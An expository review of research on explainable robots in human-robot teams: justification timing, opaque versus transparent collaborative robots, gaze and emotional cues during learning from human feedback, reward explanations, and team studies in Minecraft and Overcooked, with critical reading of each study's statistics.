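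A live display can show a robot's decision process. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) showed untrained observers a diagram of a small robot's plan that updated as the robot moved, and found that the diagram substantially improved their understanding of the robot. The plan was hand-written and its parts had names. A decision-tree policy also has such parts to display, unlike a neural network. A moving diagram suits observers better than people assembling something by hand, who would have to keep looking away from their work to follow it.

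### When is a justification worth the interruption?

Even good explanations become a nuisance if they come too often. In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023) address the complaint about sudden changes of path. They use "justification" to mean an explanation intended to persuade a person when the robot's recommendation conflicts with what she expects. She may ignore good advice that looks strange if the robot never justifies it, but if the robot always gives a justification, she gets used to the messages and stops responding to them.

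Their rule comes from the theory of the value of information, which compares the benefit of a piece of information with the cost of getting it. The robot estimates two mismatches. The first, D, is the difference between the reward it expects from its recommended route and the reward the person expects from hers. The second, T, measures how far the routes themselves differ:

T = Σ gᵈ, added up over all locations that are on one route but not the other

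Here d is the distance from the person to the location, and g is a number between 0 and 1, so differences close to her count for more. The value of a justification is the largest of three quantities, with weights that the designer tunes:

V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

The robot gives a justification only if V is greater than its cost C, which the designer also sets.

Suppose g is 0.8, β is 1 and the cost is 1. A new route differs from the old one in four squares, two of them 2 steps away and two of them 3 steps away. Then T = 2 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.51 = 2.3, which is more than the cost, so the robot explains the change. If two of the squares were 8 steps away and the other two 9, T would be only 0.6, and the robot would stay silent unless the reward mismatch was large enough. With α at 0.5 and a difference of 3 in expected reward, αD would be 1.5, and the robot would explain this distant change too.

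The hard part is knowing what the person expects. The robot assumes she is still working from the last recommendation she received. This is reasonable in the search game, where all her information about the targets comes from the robots. At a workbench, she may have noticed something herself or rejected the last recommendation, and the robot would then measure the mismatch against a plan she isn't following.

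Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched videos of a treasure hunt with different timing rules. According to Tabrez, they rated this rule more useful on average than constant justifications or justifications at fixed intervals. The sample was small and made up of experts who watched somebody else play, so the ratings provide little evidence about whether the rule improves decisions.

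Another of Tabrez's systems provides behavioural evidence that a well-timed explanation can prevent errors. A robot arm played a colour-based version of sudoku with a person and inferred which rule she had misunderstood. When it explained the mistake she was about to make, the rate of irreversible mistakes was 20%, compared with 80% when it gave no justification.

Luebbers and colleagues also compared four types of justification in an online experiment. The justifications described either the policy, meaning the actions the robot recommends, or the environment, such as the chance of finding a target along each route, and each kind had a local and a global version. They were contrastive, explaining why to take the new route (the fact) rather than the old one (the foil).

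The policy justifications led people to comply more and decide faster. The environment justifications made the robot seem more interpretable, intelligent and trustworthy.

More influence isn't always better. The researchers recommend policy justifications when the robot is highly competent or the person isn't, and environment justifications when the robot is less competent or the person is an expert. This makes sense because an expert can use the probabilities to overrule a bad recommendation. But the designer has to know in advance who is likely to be right, and this may change from one decision to the next.

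### The case for revealing less

In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) argue that a cooperative robot can sometimes do better by hiding its internal state, even though it has exactly the same goal as its partner. This challenges the assumption, shared by all the work above, that a robot should reveal something useful.

One model treats the shared task as a game. The person and the robot receive the same reward and both know the task, but only the robot knows its own type. It may be able to lift any block, or it may be "confused" and able to lift only small ones. The person starts with a probability for each type and updates it by Bayes' rule as she watches the robot.

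Both partners move at the same time, so she has to act before she sees the robot's next move. The best joint plan assigns one action to her and one to each type of robot. It maximises the team's expected reward, weighted by her current beliefs:

V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σ b(θ) × V(next state and belief if the robot is type θ)

Here b(θ) is her belief that the robot is type θ, and r(s) is the immediate reward. The robot is opaque if, under this plan, she ends up with the same beliefs whichever type it is.

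In their simplest example, the team stands at position 0.6 on a line. A near block at position 0 is worth 1, and a far block at position 2 is worth 2. The team has five moves. The person can move 0.2 in either direction or stay put. A capable robot adds 0.1 in either direction, but a confused one can only pull 0.1 towards the near block. The person thinks there is a 20% chance the robot is capable.

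If she commits to the far block, she reaches it only with a capable robot, so her expected reward is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The near block gives a guaranteed reward of 1. In the optimal plan, both types of robot head for the near block from the start, so she never learns which type she has.

The result depends on how fast she learns. Suppose she and a capable robot both start by moving towards the far block. If she understood at once what the robot's move meant, they could still reach that block in the remaining four moves. If the robot turned out to be confused, they would still have time to go back to the near block. Trying this would earn 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, more than the 1 they would get from the near block. But if one move raises her belief that the robot is capable only from 20% to 40%, committing to the far block is still worth only 0.8 to her, so she turns back despite the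 robot's signal.

Short interactions have a similar effect, because moves the robot uses to show its type leave fewer for the task. In simulations, Sagheb and colleagues found that opaque behaviour was optimal from more starting points when there were fewer moves or the person learned more slowly. With only a few moves, it was sometimes optimal even when the person was an ideal learner.

In an online study, 30 participants shared control of a simulated car with a robot for three moves at a time while the car passed another vehicle, turned or parked. Teams earned more with the opaque robot overall, and significantly more in passing and turning. The significance test treated 180 pairs of drives from 30 people as independent, which overstates the significance somewhat.

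In the laboratory, 13 people built towers with a real robot arm. They correctly identified its type 75% of the time when it was transparent and 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it was opaque. But they earned more with the opaque arm. People did not clearly prefer one robot to the other in either study.

### What did the opaque robot hide?

The rewards in the tower task explain much of this result. The team gained 0.5 when the person and the robot picked the same block and lost 0.5 when they picked different ones. A taller block added only 0.1. The opaque arm picked the same block regardless of its own type, so people could match it without knowing what the arm could do. The transparent arm changed its choice of block to reveal its type, which made its next move harder to guess.

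The opaque arm hid its capabilities but was probably easier to predict, as Sagheb and colleagues suggest, so it was less transparent in one way and more transparent in another. Their experiments are better evidence for making robots behave consistently than for having them hide what they can do.

The design of the comparison also favoured the opaque robot, because the researchers made the other one transparent by giving it a bonus for revealing moves, so it gave up some of the team's reward to communicate. The experiments don't show that a robot should hide a fault, and they included only two types of robot and brief, low-stakes tasks. A factory worker who shares a bench with the same arm for months has plenty of time to benefit from learning what it can't lift.

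The best reply is that the robot in these experiments could communicate only by moving, which made information unusually hard to convey. If it could announce its type before the first move in the line task, the team would go to the far block if the robot was capable and to the near one if it was confused. The average reward would again be 1.2 instead of 1, however slowly the person learned from the robot's movements. In the tower task, an arm that could lift only small blocks could have told people so at the start. They could then have matched it just as easily, and built taller towers with the capable arm.

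Communicating in words also has drawbacks, which Luebbers and colleagues' rule takes into account, and sometimes there is no time for it. During an overtaking manoeuvre, the better partner may be a robot that behaves the same way whatever its type. Its designers could still tell the driver about its limits before she sets off.

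## How does showing its state help people teach a robot?

A person teaching a robot responds to what she thinks it is trying to do, and the robot updates its values and policy from her response. If she is wrong about its internal state, it can learn the wrong thing. In *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, Breazeal (2009) describes teaching as a joint activity in which teacher and learner each form a model of the other and adjust to it. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) lists as one of the main motives for research on explainable robots that a teacher who can see the robot's internal state can give it more informative examples.

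In the computer game Sophie's Kitchen, players teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by giving it positive and negative rewards. The robot uses Q-learning, so it applies each reward to the action it has just taken. But *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal) reports that people also used rewards to suggest what the robot should do next. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) reports that 15 of 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, presumably to get the robot to pick it up. If the robot had just turned towards the oven, that reward would raise the value of turning towards the oven rather than picking up the bowl. Players gave fewer such rewards towards the end of their sessions, which suggests they noticed the hints weren't working.

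Thomaz then added a separate way to give hints. A player could click on an object, and the robot's next action would involve it. With these hints, the robot learned the task in fewer actions and failed less often, but it still gave no sign of when it needed one.

### Looking before acting

To give that sign, Thomaz made the robot look at the objects it was considering:

1. The robot finds the actions with the highest Q-values, within a set margin.
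2. It turns to the object involved in each of these actions for one second.
3. If the player clicks on an object, it picks an action that involves that object. Otherwise it picks at random, favouring actions with higher values.
4. It acts, waits briefly for a reward and updates its Q-values.

Suppose the margin is 1, and the Q-values are 6 for picking up the bowl, 5.5 for the tray and 2 for the spoon. The robot looks at the bowl and the tray but not at the spoon. As learning separates the values, it looks at fewer objects and acts sooner.

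Thomaz tested this online by comparing players who saw the robot's gaze with players who did not but could give the same rewards and guidance. The share of guidance given when the robot had three or more actions in contention was 36% without gaze and 48% with it. The share given when three or fewer actions were in contention fell from 85% without gaze to 79% with it. (Guidance given with exactly three actions in contention counts in both shares, so they add up to more than 100%.) Both differences were significant in one-tailed tests. Thomaz concludes that players who saw the gaze gave more guidance when the robot needed it and less when it did not.

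Extra time to respond may explain part of this. The robot with gaze looked at each object for a second, so it paused longer when it had more options, while the robot without gaze always waited the same time. Players who saw the gaze therefore had more time to click at the moments that counted as uncertain. Testing a robot that paused for just as long without looking at anything would have separated the effect of the gaze from the effect of the extra time. The comparison also covers only the timing of guidance, so it doesn't show how much faster the robot learned because of the gaze.

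Close Q-values are also an imperfect sign that the robot needs help. The robot looks back and forth between the bowl and the tray when it has learned nothing about them, but it does the same when it has learned that either will do.

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared feedback that people chose to give with feedback the system requested. In their virtual reality experiment, where a robot was learning to move safely around people, the voluntary feedback better reflected how safe people felt. Gaze may be a reasonable compromise between waiting for feedback and asking for it outright, because it invites a response but leaves the teacher free to ignore it. Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from human feedback. All 20 measured effects on both the robot and the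 person, but only one assessed how explainable the robot was.

### What Leonardo's gaze prevented

Thomaz also tested such cues on Leonardo, a furry robot with a very expressive face. People taught it the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. Leonardo wasn't using reinforcement learning, but the task resembled it in that an unnoticed naming mistake caused trouble later. For half the participants, the robot followed their pointing with its eyes, shrugged when confused and looked back at them when it was done. For the others, it looked straight ahead, moved only to do the task and revealed what it knew only when asked.

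| | With cues | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the task | 105 s | 176 s |
| With no more than one error | 90 s | 82 s |
| With two or more errors | 112 s | 293 s |
| Requests to point to a button | 1.4 | 6.9 |

The overall difference in time was not quite significant (p = 0.082), but it was significant in sessions with two or more errors (p = 0.008). Thomaz analysed only 18 sessions and, judging by the averages, the second comparison was of six people with four. The number of errors could also depend on the cues, so the two groups may not be comparable. The videos are more persuasive because they show how the cues worked. When someone wanted to name the blue button but saw the robot staring at the red one, she quickly pointed to the red one and named that instead. Without the gaze, she would have noticed the mismatch only when the robot pressed the wrong button.

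When nothing went wrong, the cues didn't save time. In sessions with at most one error, naming the buttons took longer with the cues (41 seconds against 25) because people waited for the robot to look at each button and back. Breazeal reports that people in later studies also waited for eye contact before giving the next hint. Showing what a robot has learned doesn't always help, either. *Unveiling the Learning Curve* describes a study by Hirschmanner and colleagues in which a Pepper robot pointed and looked at objects, or listed the words it had learned on its tablet. Neither method significantly increased transparency.

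### Turning the learning signal into an emotion

Leonardo could also use facial expressions to show what was happening in its learning, such as a surprised look for two or three seconds when something new happened and the robot began to form a task about it. Thomaz chose these expressions by hand. Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, propose deriving such expressions from the learning algorithm. They argue that people already read a child's emotions as signs of how the child's learning is going, and that a robot could use the same signals with teachers who know nothing about Q-values.

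Their starting point is the temporal-difference error, the quantity in brackets in the Q-learning update:

TD = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first two terms are a new estimate of the action's value, based on the reward and the next state. The last term is the old estimate. If the error is positive, the action turned out better than the old estimate predicted.

Suppose the arm at the workbench has a Q-value of 6 for handing over a part. It hands one over, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state where the best action is worth 8. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the error is 8.2 − 6 = 2.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Q-value rises to 6.22.

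In *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning* (Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, 2023), a robot expresses joy after a positive error and distress after a negative one. It also simulates the next steps, and expresses hope if it predicts a positive error or fear if it predicts a negative one. The arm would therefore express joy at this hand-over.

If each hand-over goes the same way and the next state is still worth 8, the error shrinks by a tenth each time, to 1.98, then 1.78 and so on. With the threshold of 0.2 that Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens used, the arm stops expressing joy at the 24th hand-over, though that hand-over went exactly as well as the first. The expression accurately shows that the robot's expectations are changing, but a teacher who takes joy to mean "this was right" might think she had started doing something wrong.

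Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens tested the mapping on 61 adults, who taught a small humanoid NAO robot the names of three colours. The person named a colour, the robot changed its eyes to red, green or blue, and the person confirmed whether it was right. One version of the robot showed no emotions. Another expressed them through poses and short phrases such as "Hooray". A third also gave the reason for its hope or fear, for example by saying it was hoping for green.

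The emotions made no significant difference to how quickly the robot learned, which colours people chose to teach, or how they rated the robot overall. Novelty was the only individual scale that differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, with people finding the robot with emotions more novel than the one without.

In this task, the colour of the robot's eyes already showed whether it had been right, so its joy or distress added almost no information. The researchers had also fixed the rewards in advance, so teachers could differ only in how well they chose the next colour. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens recommend more complex tasks that give the robot more autonomy and in which its emotion shows people how they could influence its actions.

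They describe two earlier studies of this kind. One, in which people watched videos of the robot, was inconclusive, and the other found a slight increase in transparency. A teaching experiment with the humanoid robot iCub, whose expressions were also based on the temporal-difference error, had a better result. Teachers understood the learning process better when the robot was expressive, but its movements, especially its gaze, were more informative than its face. So far, there is more evidence for showing teachers what a robot may do next than for showing them whether its last result was unexpected.

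### Learning the way the person asked

Another option is to make the robot's learning fit what the teacher already expects. In *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (2023), Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues had people set up a grid with obstacles and a goal, then choose whether the robot should pass obstacles clockwise or anticlockwise, or keep to the north or the south.

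A shield, a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out, applies the person's preference. If the chosen action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a random safe one. It then switches to the person's preferred action if that action is safe and its Q-value is at least as high as the current choice's. Suppose the person prefers "up", which has a Q-value of 2. If the robot is exploring and tries "left", with a Q-value of 1, the shield makes it go up. If it picks "right", with a Q-value of 3, the shield doesn't interfere. Once the robot reliably picks the action with the highest Q-value, the preference can only decide between actions tied for the highest Q-value. It therefore matters most during early exploration, when the robot's behaviour would otherwise look most erratic.

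When the shield replaces an action, the robot can explain what would have happened if it had kept the original one. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared four robots: one that followed preferences, one that gave explanations, one that did both and one that did neither. Each of 26 participants worked with all four and rated them on three seven-point scales. The scales measured how well participants understood why the robot moved as it did (legibility), how well they understood what it would do next (predictability), and how far it behaved as they expected (expectability). The table gives the p-value where the first robot in a pair scored significantly higher and a dash where there was no significant difference.

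| Comparison | Legibility | Predictability | Expectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations only, neither | – | – | – |
| Preferences only, neither | – | – | – |
| Preferences only, explanations only | 0.017 | – | – |
| Both, neither | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Both, explanations only | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Both, preferences only | – | – | 0.037 |

Preferences improved legibility more than explanations did, and the robot that combined them scored highest. But neither preferences nor explanations alone were significantly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't correct for the six comparisons on each scale. A simple correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.008, and preferences would no longer have a significant advantage over explanations. On all three scales, the combined robot would still be significantly better than the one that only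 explained itself.

People rated the robot as less sociable when it asked for their preference, ignored it and then explained itself than when it did neither. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that people felt disregarded. A simpler reason may also be that ignoring preferences gave the robot fewer occasions to explain itself, if it did so only when the shield replaced an action, as in the published algorithm.

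All of these results are people's ratings of their own understanding. Nobody tested whether these people could predict the robot's next move or teach it better. People gave their preference only once, before the robot began learning. On the researchers' map, following a preference to keep north or go clockwise helped the robot collect rewards faster, but following one to keep south or go anticlockwise slowed it down.

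### Showing people the reward the robot has inferred

A robot can also try to infer a person's whole reward function, including how much she cares about things like speed and safety. The robot may act sensibly for a long time even if its estimate is wrong, so she may not know there is an error to correct. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that people would teach more efficiently if they could see where the robot's estimate differed from their preferences.

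Sanneman and Shah divide explanations of rewards into two families. Feature-space explanations give the reward's features and their weights, showing all of them, a subset, or groups that form broader concepts. Policy-space explanations show behaviour that follows from the reward, such as the best and worst routes, clips of important moments or, with reward decomposition, how much each part of the reward contributes to an action's value. Sanneman and Shah expect features and weights to work better in simple tasks, and behaviour to work better when there are many features or when the features mean little to people.

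They also propose four tests of whether a person has understood a robot's reward. She can describe in her own words how the robot decides, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several routes, or demonstrate the best route herself. The first two tests measure how much her answer overlaps with the robot's actual reward. Suppose the robot values safety and speed, with more weight on safety. If she names both features but thinks speed matters more, her answer and the actual reward contain four distinct items between them (safety, speed and the two opposite rankings). They share two of these, safety and speed, so she scores 0.5.

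The score for her demonstration is

1 − (reward of the best route − reward of her route) / reward of the best route

If the best route earns 10 and hers earns 8, she scores 0.8. The formula works only if the best reward is positive. In a task where every step reduces the reward, the best route might earn −10 and hers −20, which gives her a score of 2 when a perfect score is 1. Anyone who uses this test would need to rescale such rewards first.

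The 2021 paper describes a planned experiment in four settings, from a grid world to a task that people do while monitoring a second robot, but reports no results. Its main contribution is several ways to measure how well people understand a reward, since someone might recite the weights but fail to work out what they imply for a route.

*In Situ Bidirectional Human-Robot Value Alignment* (Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a group of scout robots explored an unknown area for a human user. Only the user knew how important each goal was, such as saving time or collecting resources. As they explored, the robots proposed what to do next, explained their decisions and used the user's feedback to revise their estimate of her values. The paper reports that robots and users could reach a shared understanding in real time.

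Explanations matter in this design because the robots treat the user's feedback as evidence about her values. Suppose a robot proposes a detour to collect resources, and the user rejects the detour because she thinks the robot is lost. The robot may conclude that she doesn't care about resources. If it had explained the detour, her answer would have been better evidence of what she wants.

### Naming the gap before asking for a lesson

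*Robots That Know What to Ask* addresses a gap in what a robot can learn from demonstrations. Someone guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table, concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Sometimes she passes close to a laptop and sometimes she stays farther away. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

The underlying model makes the problem precise. The probability that she demonstrates a path τ is proportional to

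exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)), added up over all features i

Here φᵢ is the path's score on a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much she values that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it. If βᵢ is 0, the term disappears whatever the value of θᵢ, so no number of such demonstrations can show the robot how much she values that feature.

The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If the cup passes the laptop at 20, 40 and 60 cm and tilts by 2, 3 and 4 degrees, the variances are 400 and 1, which can't be compared directly because the units differ. The robot therefore compares each variance with those from simulated demonstrators who did or did not care about that feature. A language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then says that it is uncertain how to handle the laptop and asks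 for a demonstration that focuses on it. When it learns from the demonstrations, it gives the new ones a high β for the laptop and a low β for everything else, and the old ones the reverse.

Twelve people taught a real Franka arm in three ways. In the first, the arm only asked for demonstrations. In the second, it first carried out the movement it rated best, so people could work out what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature they needed to teach. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two features, distance from a person and distance from the laptop. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that both mattered, along with keeping the cup upright and close to the table.

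| | Simple request | Watching the robot | Named feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the quality of the learned reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, a value of 1 equals the full range between the worst and best paths. Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, though the gain was only about 2% of that range. Watching the robot was no better than a simple request, and people who watched often misidentified the gap. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

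Most of the benefit came from what the robot could assume about the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, the named-feature condition also made the reward slightly worse (−0.017). When they applied the special weights in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But these weights are justified only if the robot knows what the person was attending to, and it knows this because it told her what to focus on. The experiment always named the right feature, so the results don't show what happens when the robot names the wrong one.

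The demonstrations did change. People controlled the features the robot hadn't named less tightly, as you would expect if they were concentrating on the one it had. But their distances from the named object, a laptop, also became more varied. The robot had told them which feature it was unsure about, but not what it had learned about that feature so far. Some people took the request to mean they should show a safe working distance, and moved closer to the laptop than in the other conditions. Others kept as far away as they could.

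People who preferred to watch the robot first said its path gave them something concrete to correct. The researchers suggest pairing the name of the feature with a picture of the intended behaviour. For example, the arm could say it is unsure about the laptop and then show how close it plans to pass.

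## Do explanations make human-robot teams work better?

A robot's explanations are useful to the person training it if they help that person teach better. But many people will work beside robots that somebody else has trained, and for them explanations are useful if they help the team do its job better. Experiments on whether they do have had mixed results, partly because researchers have measured different things.

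### Four outcomes that don't always move together

| Outcome | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Questions about what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next |
| Team performance | Time to finish, points scored, or share of tasks completed |
| Workload | The NASA-TLX questionnaire, six ratings that include mental demand and effort |
| Liking | Ratings of how close, intelligent, trustworthy or human-like the robot seems |

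Most of the ratings in the last row come from two questionnaires. The Godspeed questionnaire covers how human-like, lively, likeable, intelligent and safe a robot seems. Guy Hoffman's fluency questionnaire covers how smoothly the team worked and how strong a bond the person felt with the robot.

Whether a display of the robot's internal state helps the team can depend on which outcome the researcher measures. Suppose a robot arm at a workbench shows its next move on a screen. The person beside it may learn to predict its moves well, yet take longer over each part because she keeps looking up. She may not find the work any harder, and she may like the arm more because the display keeps her informed.

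### Understanding the robot while watching it

Paleja and colleagues measured understanding and performance in separate experiments with the same simulated robot. In their version of Minecraft, a human player and the robot build a house together. The robot gathers wood and stone, crafts tools and planks, and leaves its surplus in a shared chest, but only the human can place blocks.

The robot runs on two decision trees with four leaves each. One infers what the human is doing, and the other uses that inference to choose the robot's next action. The second tree has a different version for each of the five phases of building the house. Paleja and colleagues designed the trees by hand and tuned them in a pilot study with 30 people, so this robot had not learned anything. They used its trees as stand-ins for those that learning methods can produce. The experiments can therefore show how people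 use a readable policy, but not whether a learned policy would be as readable or cooperative.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a status message (a short phrase with the output of each tree), and the trees themselves with the active branches highlighted. In all three, they could see the game from both players' viewpoints. Every two minutes the game stopped, and they answered three questions for each level of situation awareness.

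| Level | Status message, compared with none | Trees, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving what is happening | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehending the robot's decisions | Better | Better |
| Projecting what it will do | No significant difference | Better |

The paper's supplement, *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming Supplementary*, reports that trees also led to better comprehension than status messages. Some of the questions it lists closely match what the trees show. For example, one asks whether the robot takes the amount of wood in the chest into account. A person who has seen the tree can answer from memory, whereas a status message contains only the resulting action. The projection questions are a harder test because they require applying the tree to a new situation, such as working out what the human should do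 to get the robot to chop wood.

This is good evidence that people can learn a small policy from a tree. But the participants had nothing to do except watch, so the experiment shows the most an explanation might achieve with a person's full attention.

### Building a house against the clock

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot as fast as they could. Each person first built it alone, then three times with the robot, once under each condition, in random order. They thought they were working with three different robots, but the policy was always the same. Half saw both of the robot's trees (or the messages from them), and half saw only the tree that chose its actions.

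The times people took to build the house alone fell into two clusters. The researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, so even the novices knew the controls.

Novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with the trees or with no explanation. They were not significantly faster with the trees than with no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the robot's inference about them as well as its choice of action.

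Trees, the only format that improved people's predictions in the first experiment, didn't make anyone measurably faster.

The split between novices and experts is this study's best-known result, but it deserves some caution. The researchers divided people into groups after seeing their build times. The slowdown among experts was only just significant (t = 2.09 with 33 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.04), and it combines both formats, so it isn't clear which one was responsible. However, each person worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between people can't account for the slowdown.

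People's ratings followed a different pattern from their build times. Both groups rated the robot with trees as more intelligent than the robot with no explanation, felt closer to it, thought it had more positive traits as a teammate, and reported a stronger working alliance. Trust rose significantly only among those who saw the action tree alone. Workload, likability, and how fluent people thought the team was didn't differ significantly between conditions.

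### Turning subtasks into messages

A learned policy can produce status messages too, if its designers give it the right structure. In a hierarchical policy, a high-level policy picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and a low-level policy picks the movements that carry it out. If people define and name the subtasks before training, the robot can report its current subtask without a second model to interpret its behaviour.

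*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) describes a policy of this kind, called HA², for the cooking game Overcooked-AI. Players have to coordinate at both levels. They waste effort if two of them each fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking, and they have to avoid bumping into each other.

Fernandes and Sardinha kept HA²'s low-level policies and trained a new high-level policy by reinforcement learning, with the agent playing alongside a copy of itself. The new policy picks one of twelve options, such as "pick up onion from dispenser", "serve soup" or waiting, at every step of the game, ten times a second. It often switches options even when the agent's work is going steadily. In a pilot study, eight graduate students found a running display of these choices overwhelming.

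The researchers therefore limited messages to four occasions:

- **The person is in the way.** "Moving around you to …"
- **The subtask is essential to progress**, such as adding the last onion a soup needs. "I'll …"
- **The agent has walked a set distance since its last message.** "I'm going to …"
- **The agent has switched to a new subtask.** "Now I'll …"

If more than one message applies, a priority order determines which one the person gets. The agent then stays silent for at least six seconds, so it can announce at most 14 of the 800 choices it makes in an 80-second round.

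These messages are faithful because each one names the subtask directing the agent's movements at that moment, though the policy may select a different subtask a tenth of a second later.

### Silence, text and speech in the kitchen

Fernandes and Sardinha tested the messages on 38 people, who each played four rounds with the agent online. One group got no messages. Another saw them for four seconds at a time in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and a third heard the same words in a synthetic voice.

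| | No messages | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |
| Human-likeness (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.11 | 2.44 |

The two groups with messages averaged 114 points overall, 11 fewer than the group without. The difference is about half the value of a soup, which earns 20 points, and was not significant (p = 0.136). Workload didn't differ significantly either.

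The study was too small to detect anything but large effects. The researchers calculated that it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between messages and no messages only if that difference was at least 0.86 standard deviations. The observed difference was 0.51. To detect a difference of that size reliably, they would have needed about 60 people in each of two groups.

The study was small and its result was null, but the reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about 25 points worse with messages to about 4 points better. A substantial benefit is therefore unlikely for people like these participants, while a loss of a whole soup's worth of points remains possible. The result may not apply to other groups, because the participants were mostly young academics who rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10.

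Fernandes and Sardinha give more weight to the rate of improvement, which was highest with speech. They suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent, though this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.087). The speech group may have improved faster only because it started lower and caught up. If each group's scores rose in a straight line, the group without messages went from about 118 points to 132, while the speech group went from about 99, roughly one soup behind, to 133. The voice may have distracted the speech group at first, or its ten members may have started slowly by chance.

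The figure is also sensitive to individual participants. In Fernandes and Sardinha's extended abstract on the same experiment, the improvement without messages is 5.39 points per round instead of 4.57, and the p-value is 0.158. Judging by the degrees of freedom, that analysis left out one person.

### Did the agent break its promises?

The clearest difference was in the bond people felt with the agent, which speech lowered significantly compared with both text and silence. This result holds after correction for the 13 scales the researchers tested. Text and silence did not differ significantly from each other.

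Their explanation is that speech made the agent sound like a partner committed to its words, but the agent then didn't do what it had announced. One participant who read the messages noticed in the last two rounds that the agent kept saying it would do one thing and then did another, and began to watch its actions instead. A participant who heard the messages had expected to coordinate better with the agent over time, but felt that it got in the way more each round. Players without messages saw the same changes of direction but had no announcements to compare them with, and one wrote of having become friends with the agent.

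The account is plausible and fits how the policy works. The agent is model-free, so it doesn't plan ahead, and nothing commits it to its last choice. A message can therefore describe the current decision accurately and still mislead someone about what the agent will do over the next three seconds.

A comparison with the Minecraft robot also supports it. According to the supplement, that robot finished each action before choosing another, so a status message stayed true until the action was done. Explanations strengthened the working alliance in that experiment. But the two experiments differ in many other ways. For example, nobody in the Minecraft experiment heard the robot speak.

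Fernandes and Sardinha didn't test their account directly. They could test it with an agent that keeps to its announced subtask, or they could count the announcements the agent didn't follow in each player's log and check whether people who heard more of them felt less of a bond. They acknowledge that the voice itself may have caused the penalty, since the synthetic speech came from each participant's browser and its quality varied. Text may also have carried no penalty because people missed it. One participant noticed the messages only in the last round.

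Another problem is that the extended abstract reports no significant effect on any scale of the same two questionnaires. In the longer paper, the researchers describe in detail how they regrouped and reverse-scored the items, so a change in scoring could account for the discrepancy, but this is a guess. Until someone repeats the experiment, the effect of speech on the bond is interesting but unconfirmed.

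One player said the agent cooperated but didn't coordinate, because they couldn't divide up the work or tell it to act differently. Another would rather have heard "get out of the way" than "I'm trying to serve a plate". Both wanted an agent that responded to them, but this one had no model of what its partner was trying to do.

### Seven kinds of explanation and the same decisions

Perhaps status messages are the wrong kind of explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared seven kinds of explanation with giving none, in an online experiment with 286 people. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as what an imaginary person would probably do next. A virtual assistant, pictured as a Nao robot, suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five of the 14 main ones.

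The explanations were:

- a sentence naming the most relevant feature of the situation
- a counterfactual (what would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to be right)
- a decision tree
- a table of probabilities
- the percentage of experts who chose each answer
- three similar cases
- a list of features with relevance scores

The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly, how long they took, how much they trusted the assistant, or how often they accepted its suggestions, right or wrong. It did affect how explainable they found the assistant, rated on a scale from 30 to 210. Counterfactuals averaged 177, significantly more than the 158 for no explanation. Probability tables averaged 145, significantly less than every other kind of explanation.

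Silva and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explainability improves performance, because people who found the assistant more explainable also answered slightly more questions correctly. The correlation is 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation. Doing well could also have led participants to rate the assistant more highly, since they saw the right answer and their running score after every question and gave their ratings at the end.

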